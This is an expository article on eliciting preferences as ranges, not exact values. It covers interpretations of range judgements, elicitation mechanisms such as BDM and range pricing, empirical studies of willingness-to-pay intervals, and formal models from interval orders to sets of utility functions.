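# Eliciting preferences from ranges instead of exact values

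## What a range judgement is and how it can be read

A range judgement gives a lower and an upper bound on how much something matters to a person, instead of one number. Suppose a town council asks a resident what should count in deciding how to use a vacant plot. She answers that health matters to her "between one and three times as much" as amenity (the pleasantness of the place). This rules out amenity mattering more than health, or health mattering five times as much as amenity, but she has not said which figure within the range is right, or whether there is a single right figure at all. Decision analysts and economists answer that last question in different ways, so they can reach different conclusions from the same two numbers.

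### Preferences, weights and money

A preference is a comparison. The resident prefers a park to a car park if she would rather have the park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that disciplines analyse preferences differently, but they all treat them as comparisons. Elicitation means finding out someone's preferences, usually by asking questions. A value function represents those preferences as numbers, with a higher number for whatever the person likes better.

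Most options are good in some respects and bad in others, so analysts usually build the number up from parts. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, set out the standard form. The separate respects are attributes, here health and amenity. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute. Each attribute has a weight, which says how much it counts, and the weights sum to one. The value of an option x is then

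V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where w₁ is the weight of the first attribute and v₁(x) is the option's score on it. A function of this shape is an additive value function. The weights mean something only relative to the scales: a weight on health compares the step from the worst to the best health score with the same step on amenity, and not health in the abstract with amenity in the abstract.

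Suppose there are two attributes whose weights sum to one. If health has between one and three times the weight of the other attribute, its weight is between 0.5 and 0.75.

| Option | Health score | Amenity score | Value if health counts the same | Value if health counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| Park | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| Flower garden | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.325 |

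The park beats the flower garden throughout the range, even though the garden is prettier, so the council can drop the garden without asking the resident anything more. The council can't choose between the clinic and the park from her answer alone. They tie when health counts 1.8 times as much as amenity. The park is better below that ratio, and the clinic is better above it.

Economists more often measure value in money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something, and a range judgement about it is a pair of sums. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) use a similar money scale for lotteries. One of their lotteries has a 60% chance of paying £35 and otherwise pays £17. They imagine a participant who is sure she prefers the lottery to any certain sum up to £23, sure she prefers the money from £27 upwards, and unsure about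 the sums in between.

### Why people do not just give the number

Working out an exact value takes time and effort, which Salo and Hämäläinen give as one reason for using the information already available. Another reason they give is that if an analyst forces people to be more exact than they feel, those people may stop trusting the results because they know how uncertain the inputs were.

Persichina and Kriström (2022) argue in *Self-selected intervals in psycho-physic experiments and the measurement of willingness to pay* that people find it especially hard to construct a representative value for unfamiliar goods. Cleaner seawater, for example, isn't sold in shops, so people have no practice in pricing it. Familiar goods are also hard to value exactly, because doing so requires trading one attribute off against another. *Valuation uncertainty*, which proposes a paid task for measuring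 value ranges, attributes the ranges to this difficulty.

The remaining possibility is that the person has no exact value to report. Persichina and Kriström recount experiments in which Ariely and colleagues asked participants whether they would pay, or accept, a given sum to listen to a poetry reading. The experimenters concluded that some participants had no valuation of the experience before they were asked. A person in that position gives a range because she has no exact value, not because she is lazy or secretive.

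### Four readings of the same range

The most common reading treats the range as an imprecise report of an exact value. The resident's true ratio is, say, 2.2, but she finds it hard to state. Belyaev and Kriström design a survey method around the observation that people often find it difficult to report a precise figure. Hanley and Kriström start from a similar premise in *What's it worth?*. They asked 783 residents of two Scottish towns how much more they would pay in water rates for a cleaner local beach. Respondents ticked the sums they would definitely pay, crossed the sums they would definitely not pay, and left the rest blank. Hanley and Kriström assume that each person's maximum willingness to pay is at least the highest tick and less than the lowest cross, but the responses provide no test of that assumption. By their count, 781 of the 783 people gave an interval. This probably overstates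 how many were unsure, since about 36% of the sample gave an upper figure of zero, which leaves no room for a range.

A similar reading also puts an exact value inside the range, but holds that the person could find it with some effort. The resident could visit the plot, look up how far the nearest doctor is, and think about it for an afternoon. The practical question is then whether asking her for an exact value is worth that effort, rather than how to ask. If the council were choosing only between the park and the garden, the afternoon would be wasted. Hanley and Kriström offer slight evidence for this reading. The longer respondents had lived in the area, the smaller the gap between their two figures, as one would expect if familiarity helps people find their value. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, and they say they had no conceptual model behind the interpretation.

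A range can also be read as a complete description of the resident's preference. She then has no exact ratio, and every figure from one to three represents her equally well. Persichina and Kriström adopt this reading for an experiment in which 60 participants listened to recordings of Stockholm street noise and stated the least and the most they would consider reasonable to pay each month for quiet. They assume that a participant might settle on any sum within the interval and that each such sum counts as a true valuation. They point out that Belyaev and Kriström, with a similar set-up, had assumed that the person has a single exact value but struggles to report it. Kriström co-wrote both papers, so the difference is not between rival schools. The same data are compatible with either assumption.

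Finally, an analyst can treat the range as a summary of a probability distribution, which may describe either the analyst's doubt about a hidden value or how the person's answers would vary if she were asked repeatedly. Cubitt and colleagues found some support for a link between ranges and this variation. When participants valued the same lotteries twice, their valuations moved more between the two occasions for lotteries with wider average ranges. Average width accounted for about 82% of the differences between lotteries in how much valuations moved. One explanation they consider is that people have some awareness of how changeable their choices are and report it as a range.

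Two bounds do not provide the distribution needed to calculate an average. Persichina and Kriström assume that every sum in the interval is equally likely, which makes the midpoint the average. For the plot, a similar assumption can change which option comes out ahead, even when the resident's answer stays the same. If the council treats every ratio from one to three as equally likely, the average weight on health is about 0.653. This is above 0.643, the weight at which the clinic and the park tie, so the clinic comes out ahead. If the council treats every weight from 0.5 to 0.75 as equally likely, the average is 0.625 and the park comes out ahead.

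Real answers may not fit neatly into any one of these readings. Hanley and Kriström suggest that a blank on their list may mean "it depends". The person would pay that sum in some future circumstances but not in others, depending on the available substitutes and their prices. This person might have an exact value for each set of circumstances but no single value that answers the survey's question as worded.

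### What happens when someone asks a sharper question

The difference between having a hidden exact value and having no exact value matters in practice as soon as the council goes back to the resident and asks whether it is more or less than twice as much.

If her true ratio is 2.2, the correct answer is "more". That answer narrows the range to between two and three, and the council learns that the clinic beats the park at every ratio in that range. She might answer wrongly, but a further question could catch the mistake.

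Now suppose that every ratio from one to three is equally acceptable to her. She may still say "more", because people tend to answer the questions they are asked. The council does the same arithmetic and recommends the clinic. But "less" would have been just as good an answer and would not have ruled out the park, so the recommendation rests on an answer she had no grounds for. From the range, the council could have concluded that the clinic and the park are both acceptable to her and the garden is not, since the garden loses to the park at every ratio she accepts.

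Being able to give an exact number when required to doesn't show that a person has an exact value. Cubitt and colleagues required every participant to mark a switching point, the sum at which they would change from the lottery to the money, because the payment rule depended on it. Even participants who had just said they were unsure had to mark one. The researchers treat the mark as the participant's best estimate of what the lottery is worth to them, which is reasonable, but a participant with no exact value could have made the same mark.

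Other evidence is suggestive but does not settle whether people have exact values. If a little practice were enough to uncover a hidden value, ranges should narrow when people value the same thing again. Cubitt and colleagues found no systematic tendency for ranges to narrow or widen. This is evidence against the view that people only need another try, but weaker evidence against a value that stays hidden, and valuing a lottery twice gives people far less experience than living beside a beach for twenty years. Persichina and Kriström also cite a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which seeing a social security number changed the values people then put on familiar goods, although they knew the number had nothing to do with the goods. We would expect this if people have no exact value and base their answer on whatever they have just seen. But an irrelevant number could also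 mislead someone who has an exact value and cannot find it.

Cubitt and colleagues compare being unsure of a preference with being unsure of a fact. Someone who, in December 2014, could not say whether François Hollande was President of France lacked sufficient reasons for an answer, even though there was one. They think the comparison is worth exploring but do not claim that preferences work the same way. Readings of a range judgement differ on whether there is also an answer when someone is unsure of a preference.

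### Incomplete information and imprecise preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. A gap is uniquely resolvable if there is a complete preference behind it that observation or reflection can uncover. It is multiply resolvable if it could be filled in several ways and nothing yet determines which one will come about. It is irresolvable if it cannot be filled.

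When a range reflects incomplete information, the person has an exact value, but the questions so far have only bounded it. This is the only case in which further questions could find an exact value. When a preference is imprecise, the person has no exact value, so the range describes the preference itself rather than ignorance of it. Philosophers have built formal models of what values would have to be like for preferences to be imprecise in this way.

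Salo and Hämäläinen prefer "incomplete" to "imprecise" for the information that ranges provide, and observe that other analysts use "imprecise" and "partial" in much the same sense. Their main argument is that further statements can complete the information, which assumes that there is an exact value to find. They also argue that the ranges themselves are not imprecise, because the two bounds are exact numbers. This is true, but it means that a person who could not give one exact number now has to give two. If she has a hidden value, she can set the bounds wide to be safe, and the range is still correct as long as it contains that value. If she has no exact value, she may not know where the acceptable figures stop, and by giving exact bounds she then claims more than she knows.

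### Where range judgements came from

Range judgements entered decision analysis in the 1980s through the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Thomas Saaty's method for deriving weights from pairwise comparisons. In each comparison, the person rates how much more important one item is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. Saaty and Vargas (1987), in *Uncertainty and rank order in the analytic hierarchy process*, attached an interval to each comparison to measure the person's uncertainty. They used the distribution reading from the start, drawing values at random from the intervals, computing the weights many times, and estimating the probability that one option would change places with another.

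Arbel (1989) noticed that some people resisted giving single numbers and attributed this to uncertainty about the correct level of intensity, which implies that a correct level exists. He proposed letting them state a range of scale values, with no probabilities attached. The possible sets of weights were exactly those that satisfied the bounds. In *Interactive Decision Support Through Interval Judgments*, Salo and Hämäläinen give the example of one item being two to four times as important as another. They showed how to compute the consequences of many such statements efficiently by treating each bound as a linear constraint on the weights.

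Economists came to ranges a different way, by trying to value public goods and safety, which have no market price. In *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) studied why people demand more money to accept a higher risk of road injury than they would pay for a lower one. They found that preferences for safety were significantly imprecise, but that this imprecision could explain only part of the disparity. In *Coherent arbitrariness*, Hanley, Kriström and Shogren (2009) gave the range a name in environmental economics, the "value gap" between the most a person is sure she would pay and the least she is sure she would not pay.

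## How to ask for a range, and whether the answers can be trusted

The easiest way to get a range is to ask for two numbers. The respondent then needs to know what each number means and have a reason to report it truthfully. Survey designers have handled these two problems in different ways, and their choices affect how wide the ranges are.

### What the respondent sees

To give a self-selected interval, the respondent fills in two blanks without any suggested amounts. The interval's meaning depends on the wording around the blanks. In *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty*, Braun, Rehdanz and Schmidt (2016) criticise a Swedish survey about wild salmon in which Håkansson asked people to complete the statement "I am willing to pay between … and …". One respondent might write the most she could imagine paying in the second blank, and another the most she would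 probably pay. In their own survey, Braun and colleagues define the lower figure as the monthly sum the person would definitely pay, and the upper figure as the sum at or above which she would definitely refuse. Persichina and Kriström asked what people considered reasonable to pay, which is a different question because someone can think a price reasonable and still not want to pay it.

A payment ladder, like the one in Hanley and Kriström's beach survey, lists sums of money that respondents tick if they would pay them, cross if they would not, and leave blank if they are unsure. The gaps between the sums limit how precise the answers can be. If the list goes from £10 to £20 with nothing between, someone who would pay exactly £14 ticks £10 and crosses £20, and the analyst records a range even though that person had no doubts. Other surveys ask how certain people are about each amount, using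 a scale such as 0% to 100%. Håkansson objects that being 60% certain of paying $100 is not the same as being willing to pay $60 on average.

In *Interval Bidding in a Distribution Elicitation Format*, Mahieu, Wolff and Shogren (2014) let people give a range of sums for protecting elephants and choose a distribution over it, which shows the analyst which sums they lean towards. The distributions varied greatly from person to person, which is evidence against Persichina and Kriström's assumption that every sum in an interval is equally likely. But choosing a distribution is harder than giving two numbers. Someone who can't name one exact value may not have a particular distribution in mind either, and may pick whichever one looks sensible.

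Researchers can also get a range without asking participants whether they are unsure. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, participants face a list of choices between, say, a lottery with an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure sum that rises from row to row. In each row they enter a whole number from 0 to 10, which sets the chance of getting each option. Entering 5 makes the two options equally likely, while 0 or 10 picks one of them for certain. The range runs from the smallest to the largest sure sum at which the participant enters a number from 1 to 9.

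### Making it costly to misstate one price

In most surveys, people face no consequences for misstating how much they value something. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a procedure that gives them a reason to be truthful, provided there is something to sell. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the seller draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the amount she stated, she must buy at that price. Otherwise, she can't buy.

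Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth exactly $3.50 to her. If she says $3.00 in the hope of a bargain and the price is $3.25, she misses a purchase that would have left her 25 cents better off. Her answer doesn't affect the price, only whether she buys. If she says $4.00 and the price is $3.75, she has to overpay by 25 cents. So she can't do better than to say $3.50, whatever the price turns out to be.

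All this requires that she understands the rule and believes that her answer can't change the price. In theory, the set of prices the seller might draw shouldn't affect her answer either. The *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) describes an experiment that varies the highest possible price. If the experimenter has fixed what the item is worth to people and they still bid differently when that price changes, the procedure is measuring something besides their value.

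### Extending the procedure to a range

Wang, Venkatesh and Chatterjee (2007), in *Reservation Price as a Range*, extended the procedure by asking for three prices instead of one. The seller has already written a price on a card in a sealed envelope. The buyer states:

1. the highest price at which she would definitely buy;
2. the price at which she is indifferent, so that there is a 50% chance she would buy;
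3. the price at which there is only a 10% chance she would buy.

If the sealed price is at or below her first figure, she must buy. If it equals the second, she draws a ball from an urn with one green and one red ball, and buys only if she draws green. If it equals the third, the urn has one green ball and nine red ones. Between two stated prices, the chance of buying falls in a straight line. Writing X₁₀₀ and X₅₀ for her first two figures, a sealed price P between them gives her a chance, in per cent, of

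50 + 50 × (X₅₀ − P) / (X₅₀ − X₁₀₀).

Wang and colleagues cannot use an urn to penalize her for misstating the price at which she would definitely not buy, so they estimate that price by extending the line. They later found that they lost little by dropping the third question and extending the line from the first two prices.

For example, a buyer's true figures might be $3.00, $3.50 and $3.90, with the line reaching zero at $4.00. If she misstates one of her figures, her chance of buying at some sealed prices will differ from the one she wanted.

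| Misstatement | Sealed price | Chance she wanted | Chance she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says $2.50 for the definite price | $2.75 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Says $3.25 for the definite price | $3.20 | 80% | 100% |
| Says $3.60 for the 10% price | $3.70 | 30% | 0% |
| Says $4.40 for the 10% price | $4.20 | 0% | 19% |

The weak point is the column of chances she wanted, because expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, gives no reason to want an 80% chance of buying at $3.20. As Agranov and Ortoleva explain, a mixture of two options is worth their probability-weighted average under this theory, so it can't be worth more than the better option. If the bar is worth exactly $3.50 to her, she should want to buy for certain at $3.25. By reporting the range in the example, she accepts a 25% chance of missing that 25-cent gain, which costs her about 6 cents on average. Her best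 reply is to answer $3.50 to all three questions.

The same is true if she doesn't know whether she will like the chocolate. She can weigh the chance that she will against the chance that she won't, and arrive at a single price above which the chocolate isn't worth buying.

Wang and colleagues argue that truthful answers are a respondent's best strategy over the whole range. That follows only if the chance that she would buy at a given price is also the chance she would like to have. A person may correctly predict that she would buy at $3.50 about half the time, depending on her mood, and still not want a draw from an urn to decide for her. The procedure works for someone who wants her chance of buying to fall gradually as the price rises. It gives less reason for truthfulness to someone with an imprecise preference, for whom neither buying nor refusing is better at the prices in the middle.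 If she doesn't mind how the draw turns out at those prices, she loses nothing by misstating her range.

### Public goods

Researchers can't sell a public good, such as a cleaner beach, to one resident at a price drawn from a sealed envelope. The usual advice for valuing public goods is to ask a single yes-or-no question and convince respondents that their answers may affect what the government does. If the question is open, a supporter of the project might overstate what she would pay if she thinks the total will decide whether it goes ahead, or understate it if she thinks her answer will set her own bill. She could shift both ends of a range for the same reasons.

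Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried another approach, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019. They analysed the answers of 195 Warsaw residents, who stated the most extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in stations, parks and other public spaces. Everyone also divided 1,000 złoty between themselves and a foundation that plants forests, knowing that the researchers would carry out the division for a few people picked at random. In one of the two groups, some of those picked would instead get the average division chosen by others who had stated a similar value for the panels. Someone who overstated her value for the panels might therefore give more to the foundation than she wanted. The incentive works only if people who value the panels similarly also tend to divide the money similarly.

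Stated values were significantly higher in the group given the incentive than in the ordinary survey. This suggests that the incentive affected the answers, but it doesn't show that they were more accurate, because nobody could observe the true values. The instructions were also harder to follow, with 58% of the group saying they definitely understood them, compared with 81% in the ordinary survey.

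Each respondent in the study stated a single willingness to pay, and Zawojska and Krawczyk then sorted these numbers into seven intervals to decide whose answers were similar. The intervals are therefore not range judgements by the respondents. The payments also gave respondents no reason to report a lower or upper bound truthfully. An analyst could try matching people on both ends of a stated range, but each group would be smaller, and both ends would need to be related to how people divided the money.

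### Do ranges predict better than single numbers?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on chocolate. They recruited 562 undergraduates at two American universities, asked them to bring about $10, and let them taste a Belgian brand that none of them had heard of. They assigned 134 students to the range method and 128 to the single-price procedure. The rest answered in other formats. On average, students in the range group said they would definitely buy at $2.97, had an even chance of buying at $3.48, and would definitely not buy at $4.19. For 106 of the 134, the range was wider than 50 cents. Students in the single-price group gave $2.94 on average, almost the same as the bottom of the average range. When the answer is binding, people asked for the most they would pay seem to give a price at which they are sure they would buy.

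Before opening the envelope, the interviewers offered each student a bar at a price between $2.50 and $3.50, which the student drew from face-down cards. Predictions from the range method were wrong for about 11% of students, against 18% for the single-price procedure, a difference significant only at the 10% level. This is also weaker evidence for ranges than it looks, because Wang and colleagues based the range method's predictions on the even-chance price alone. In effect they compared two single prices, and the one from the middle of the range predicted better than the one near the bottom. A measure that used the whole range also favoured the range method, again at the 10% level, but no card went above $3.50, so the offers hardly tested the upper ends of the ranges. A smaller study, with 91 part-time MBA students and a bottle of Australian wine, also found that the range method predicted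 purchases better.

Braun and colleagues used ranges to ask about a much less familiar topic, solar radiation management, which is a proposal to counteract climate change by putting sulphate aerosols into the stratosphere. They showed a video about it to two samples of German internet users. Most respondents preferred to limit warming through renewable energy and energy efficiency, and said how much they would pay each month for this approach if it cost more. The 776 people in one survey gave a single figure, and the 663 in the other gave a range with a minimum and a maximum.

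Among those who preferred renewables and efficiency, single answers averaged €44, while ranges averaged €52 to €126. One would expect people who disapproved more strongly of the technology to pay more to avoid it. The single answers showed no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.03 between acceptance and willingness to pay. The correlation for the midpoints of the ranges was −0.24, in the expected direction but not large. The lower figures alone had a correlation of −0.14, so the upper figures did not account for the whole difference.

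Timing is unlikely to be the main explanation for the difference. The two surveys took place almost a year apart, but when Braun and colleagues repeated both in August 2014 with some of the same people, they again found a correlation for ranges (−0.20) but not for single answers (0.01). They also excluded ranges whose upper figure was below the lower one. This is a more serious concern because it probably removed some careless respondents, who can't be spotted in a similar way when they give a single figure.

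The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.42 for ranges and 0.45 for single figures, so the ranges were not clearly more stable. The survey dates suggest that the range group waited a year between answers and the single-figure group only a month, but the paper's text gives these intervals the other way round. If the dates are right, the ranges were rather stable considering the longer wait.

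### What the width of a range measures

A wide range may suggest that someone is unsure, but the link was modest in the chocolate study. Students who were less sure about the product's quality or their own tastes tended to give wider ranges, with correlations of 0.24 for quality and 0.28 for tastes.

Width also depends on how much the person values the good. In their noise experiment, Persichina and Kriström used recordings with road noise at five levels, from 40 to 60 decibels, mixed into a quiet background. They hid these among 26 other recordings and repeated the session about two weeks later. The average interval for what people would pay to be rid of the noise ran from 53 to 158 kronor a month for the faintest level and from 220 to 416 for the loudest, so the average width rose from about 106 to 197 kronor. But once Persichina and Kriström took the interval's midpoint into account, the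 noise level did not help predict width, so the intervals were wider for louder noise because people would pay more to be rid of it.

This link is partly arithmetic. Nobody reported a negative sum, so an interval with a midpoint of 50 kronor can't be more than 100 kronor wide. The results also don't confirm Persichina and Kriström's suggestion that the intervals were truthful, because participants received 200 kronor whatever they answered and never had to pay for quiet. The study does show that an analyst shouldn't compare raw widths to see who is more unsure. Mahieu and colleagues found that uncertainty was proportional to willingness to pay, which would make width as a share of the stated value a better measure. But in the noise experiment even that share fell, from about 100% of the midpoint for the faintest noise to 63% for the loudest.

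People may also overstate how unsure they are when doing so doesn't affect their pay. In the experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, only the switching point affected payment, so participants could mark as many rows "unsure" as they liked. Agranov and Ortoleva made payment depend on the range itself by carrying out the chosen mixture for a row picked at random. Of the 148 students they analysed at the University of California, Irvine, 55% mixed over a range of values in all three questions of this kind, and 21% never did. When the choice was between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, those who mixed did so for sums from $5.30 to $11.90 on average, or about half the rows on the list.

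Carelessness doesn't easily explain why these students gave up certainty in many rows when they could have chosen one option outright. Agranov and Ortoleva also argue that students who merely wanted to please the experimenters could have mixed in far fewer rows. The format may still matter, because people who see a scale with nine mixtures may feel they ought to use some of them. Agranov and Ortoleva mention two earlier experiments in which participants could say that they were unsure or indifferent and get an even draw, and few showed a preference for randomising.

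Even a real wish to randomise may come from a precise preference. Some theories of choice allow a person to know exactly what she wants and still prefer a mixture to either option. Others treat randomising as a way to deal with options she can't rank. People of both kinds could fill in the list the same way.

Banerjee and Shogren (2013), in *Bidding Behavior given Point and Interval Values in a Second-price Auction*, avoided this problem by assigning values to the bidders. They told each of 70 students what a fictitious good was worth to them, as either an exact sum or an interval. The students then bid with one number or two. To rank interval bids, the experimenters drew a random number from each. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidders with an exact value could do no better than to enter it as both ends of their bid.

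When bidders had an exact value and the form asked for a range, 56% of bids were ranges rather than single values. On average, the lower end was 48 cents below the true value and the upper end $1.64 above it. Bidders may do this because the form has two spaces, or because a higher upper end seems to improve their chances with no downside. A range by itself is therefore poor evidence that the person has no exact value.

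Single bids were more accurate than interval bids. Bidders who had an interval value but had to enter one number usually chose one near the middle. Their average bid was $5.09, and the average midpoint of their values was $4.90. When both values and bids were intervals, the average midpoint was $6.44 for the bids and $4.90 for the values. Banerjee and Shogren call this bidding sincere because their regression could not rule out a one-to-one relationship between the two midpoints, but an average excess of $1.54 is large enough to doubt that description. The upper ends of the bids were less reliable than the lower ends, exceeding the true values by $2.12 on average, compared with 97 cents for the lower ends.

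### Faults that ranges reduce, and faults that move to the endpoints

A range is too narrow if it leaves out values that the person would accept, or her exact value if she has one. A single number is the narrowest possible range, so asking for a wider one reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Agranov and Ortoleva had the same students choose between the options without mixing them. Depending on the question, between 18% and 33% of those with a range switched at a sum outside it. In Banerjee and Shogren's auctions with interval values and bids, 37% of bids did not overlap with the interval the bidder had just been given, although some bidders may have done this on purpose. An analyst who relies on wrong bounds can rule out an option that the person would have preferred.

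People who give a range round twice, once at each endpoint. Belyaev and Kriström treat the intervals people report in surveys as rounded. Rounding outwards does little harm because the range still contains every value the person would accept, but rounding inwards can change a decision. Suppose the resident deciding about the vacant plot would accept any ratio of health to amenity from 1.6 to 2.9, but says "two to three times". The clinic beats the park at every ratio in her stated range, yet the park is better at 1.6 and 1.7. Using the midpoint of a range can also make answers look more precise than they are. In the German surveys, the median single answer was a round €20. Among respondents who strongly agreed with using the technology, the median midpoint was €27.50, which hardly anyone would give as a single answer but which can easily be the midpoint of two round numbers.

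Anchoring is the tendency for answers to move towards a number that happens to be in view. Braun and colleagues note that payment cards are prone to this, because the starting amount and the spread of amounts on the card both affect what people choose. Having people fill in their own interval in blank spaces reduces this source of anchoring, because there are no printed amounts. Letting them give a range on a ladder doesn't, because both ends still come from the printed amounts. A number from elsewhere, like the social security numbers in Ariely and colleagues' experiment, could shift both ends equally, leaving the width unchanged. The first endpoint can also become an anchor for the second. Wang and colleagues let students review all their prices before the interviewer locked them in, which allows people to correct this but doesn't ensure that they will.

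Respondents may also understand the endpoints differently. Single answers have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Wang and colleagues quote three textbook and journal definitions of the most a consumer will pay, which correspond to a 100%, a 50% and a 0% chance of buying. A range separates these meanings only if the question defines its ends, and even then one person may use a word like "definitely" when she is almost certain and another when she is fairly confident. Different definitions can produce ranges of quite different widths. In the lottery experiment, the average range was $6.60 wide when it included every row in which students gave both options some chance, but $2.70 when it included only the rows in which they gave each option at least a 40% chance.

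## What values must be like for ranges to represent them

A range describes one option, but an elicitor usually wants to know which of two options is better. Comparing options by their ranges requires a rule, and each rule works only if the person's values have a certain structure.

### One interval for each option

Under the simplest rule, each option has its own interval, and one option counts as better than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. If someone values a concert at £30 to £40 and a film at £8 to £15, the concert counts as better. If they value the film at £8 to £32 instead, neither counts as better.

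A ranking of this kind is an interval order. It meets this condition: if a is better than b, and c is better than d, then a is better than d or c is better than b. If b's upper bound is at least as high as d's, then a, which lies wholly above b, also lies wholly above d. If d's upper bound is higher, then c lies wholly above b for the same reason. Conversely, for any list of options, a transitive ranking that meets the condition fits some set of intervals. Rabinowicz (2007) cites this result, by the mathematician Peter Fishburn, in *Modeling parity and incomparability*.

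The condition is stronger than it looks. For example, someone who prefers one holiday to another and one piano to another must also prefer one of those holidays to one of those pianos, or one of the pianos to one of the holidays.

If all the intervals have the same width, that width acts as a threshold, and one option is better than another when the midpoints of their intervals are further apart than the width. Such a ranking is a semiorder, which the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1956 for people who can't detect small differences. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five, and who faces 401 cups, each a hundredth of a lump sweeter than the one before. This person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he doesn't mind which of them he gets, but he prefers the first cup to the last.

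Requiring every interval to have the same width adds another condition. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then any fourth option d must be worse than a or better than c. Intervals of unequal width can violate this condition. Suppose a is worth 7 to 8, b is worth 4 to 5, c is worth 1 to 2, and the person is so unsure about d that its interval is 0 to 9. Then d is neither better nor worse than any of the others. Money ranges are unlikely to have a constant width, because they tend to widen with the sums involved, as they did in the noise experiment.

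### The small improvement

Suppose option A is worth 4 to 8, and A+, which is A with a small improvement such as a little money, is worth 5 to 9. A+ should be better than A because it adds something good. But on the interval model it isn't better, because the two intervals overlap between 5 and 8. A+ would count as better only if its whole interval shifted above 8, which would mean the small improvement was worth more than the full width of A's interval.

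Choosing other numbers doesn't solve the problem. Rabinowicz describes a choice between a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa. Each trip is better with an extra $100, but the $100 isn't enough to make either trip better than the other. These are ordinary preferences, yet they break the condition for an interval order, which requires one of the trips with the $100 to be better than the other trip without it.

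The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a person can't give exact probabilities for two unrelated claims, or say which is more probable. Adding "and the next throw of the die won't be a six" to either claim makes it slightly less probable. Rabinowicz shows that if the person still can't say which is more probable after this change to either one, no probability intervals fit her judgements.

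The interval model is flawed because it allows any value in one interval to be paired with any value in another. For example, it allows someone to value a trip at 8 and the same trip plus $100 at 5. In *Value Relations* (2011), Rabinowicz calls the model too "atomistic" for this reason.

### Keeping the values together

The alternative is to keep a set of whole value functions. Each function gives every option an exact value, and one option is better than another if it has the higher value on every function in the set. Here are two options, A and B, and their improved versions:

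| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 to 8 |
| A+ | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 to 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 to 8 |
| B+ | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 to 9 |

A+ is one point above A on every function, so it is better even though their ranges overlap. Likewise, B+ is better than B. But A+ is worse than B on function 1 and better on functions 2 and 3, so neither A+ nor B is better than the other. The trips to Australia and South Africa follow the same pattern.

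A and B have the same range in this table, so someone who saw only the ranges couldn't tell that A+ is better than A but not better than B. That depends on which values go together, which the ranges don't show.

Economists arrived at sets of functions by dropping an axiom. The standard theory of choice between lotteries assumes completeness, which means that for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought it described people inaccurately and was hard to accept even as a standard for how they should choose. Without completeness, he could still find a single function that never contradicted a person's preferences, but such a function also ranks lotteries that the person doesn't rank.

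Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of functions can represent the preferences exactly, gaps included. They keep the other standard axioms, which in words are:

- **Reflexivity:** every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
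- **Independence:** if p is at least as good as q, this stays true when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** if one lottery stays at least as good as another while both change gradually, it is still at least as good at the point they approach.

Given these axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if Eᵤ(p) ≥ Eᵤ(q) for every u in U,

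where Eᵤ(p) is the average of u over the prizes in p, weighted by their probabilities. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the person has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either. The set is also unique in a well-defined sense, so the preferences fix it. The result needs some technical conditions on the prizes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that one common form of continuity is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not always when it has more. A survey with a finite list of prizes never meets this difficulty.

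Utility functions need a common scale before anyone can read ranges off a set of them. The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so two functions could rank every option the same way even if one puts A at 4 and the other puts it at 400. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) gives the worst consequence a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 on every function. An option's range then runs from its lowest value to its highest across the functions. Willingness to pay uses money as the common scale instead.

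A set of functions can describe incomplete information, if one function in the set is correct, or an imprecise preference, if no single function is. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses such sets for moral theories that don't assign exact values. It compares the imprecise case to asking for the latitude of Chile. Chile runs from about 17 to 56 degrees south, so the best answer is a range, even for someone who knows exactly where the country is.

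### Whether intervals can represent parity

Philosophers took up interval models because of a relation that Ruth Chang calls parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par as artists. If they were equally good, a slightly better Mozart would have to be better than Michelangelo, but Chang thinks he needn't be.

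Chang has a separate argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. It starts with a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart and improves him by small steps, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. The bad sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang thinks that no such step could make him incomparable. Rabinowicz points out that this resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If it is vague where comparability stops, each step can seem to preserve it even though the last sculptor isn't comparable with Mozart.

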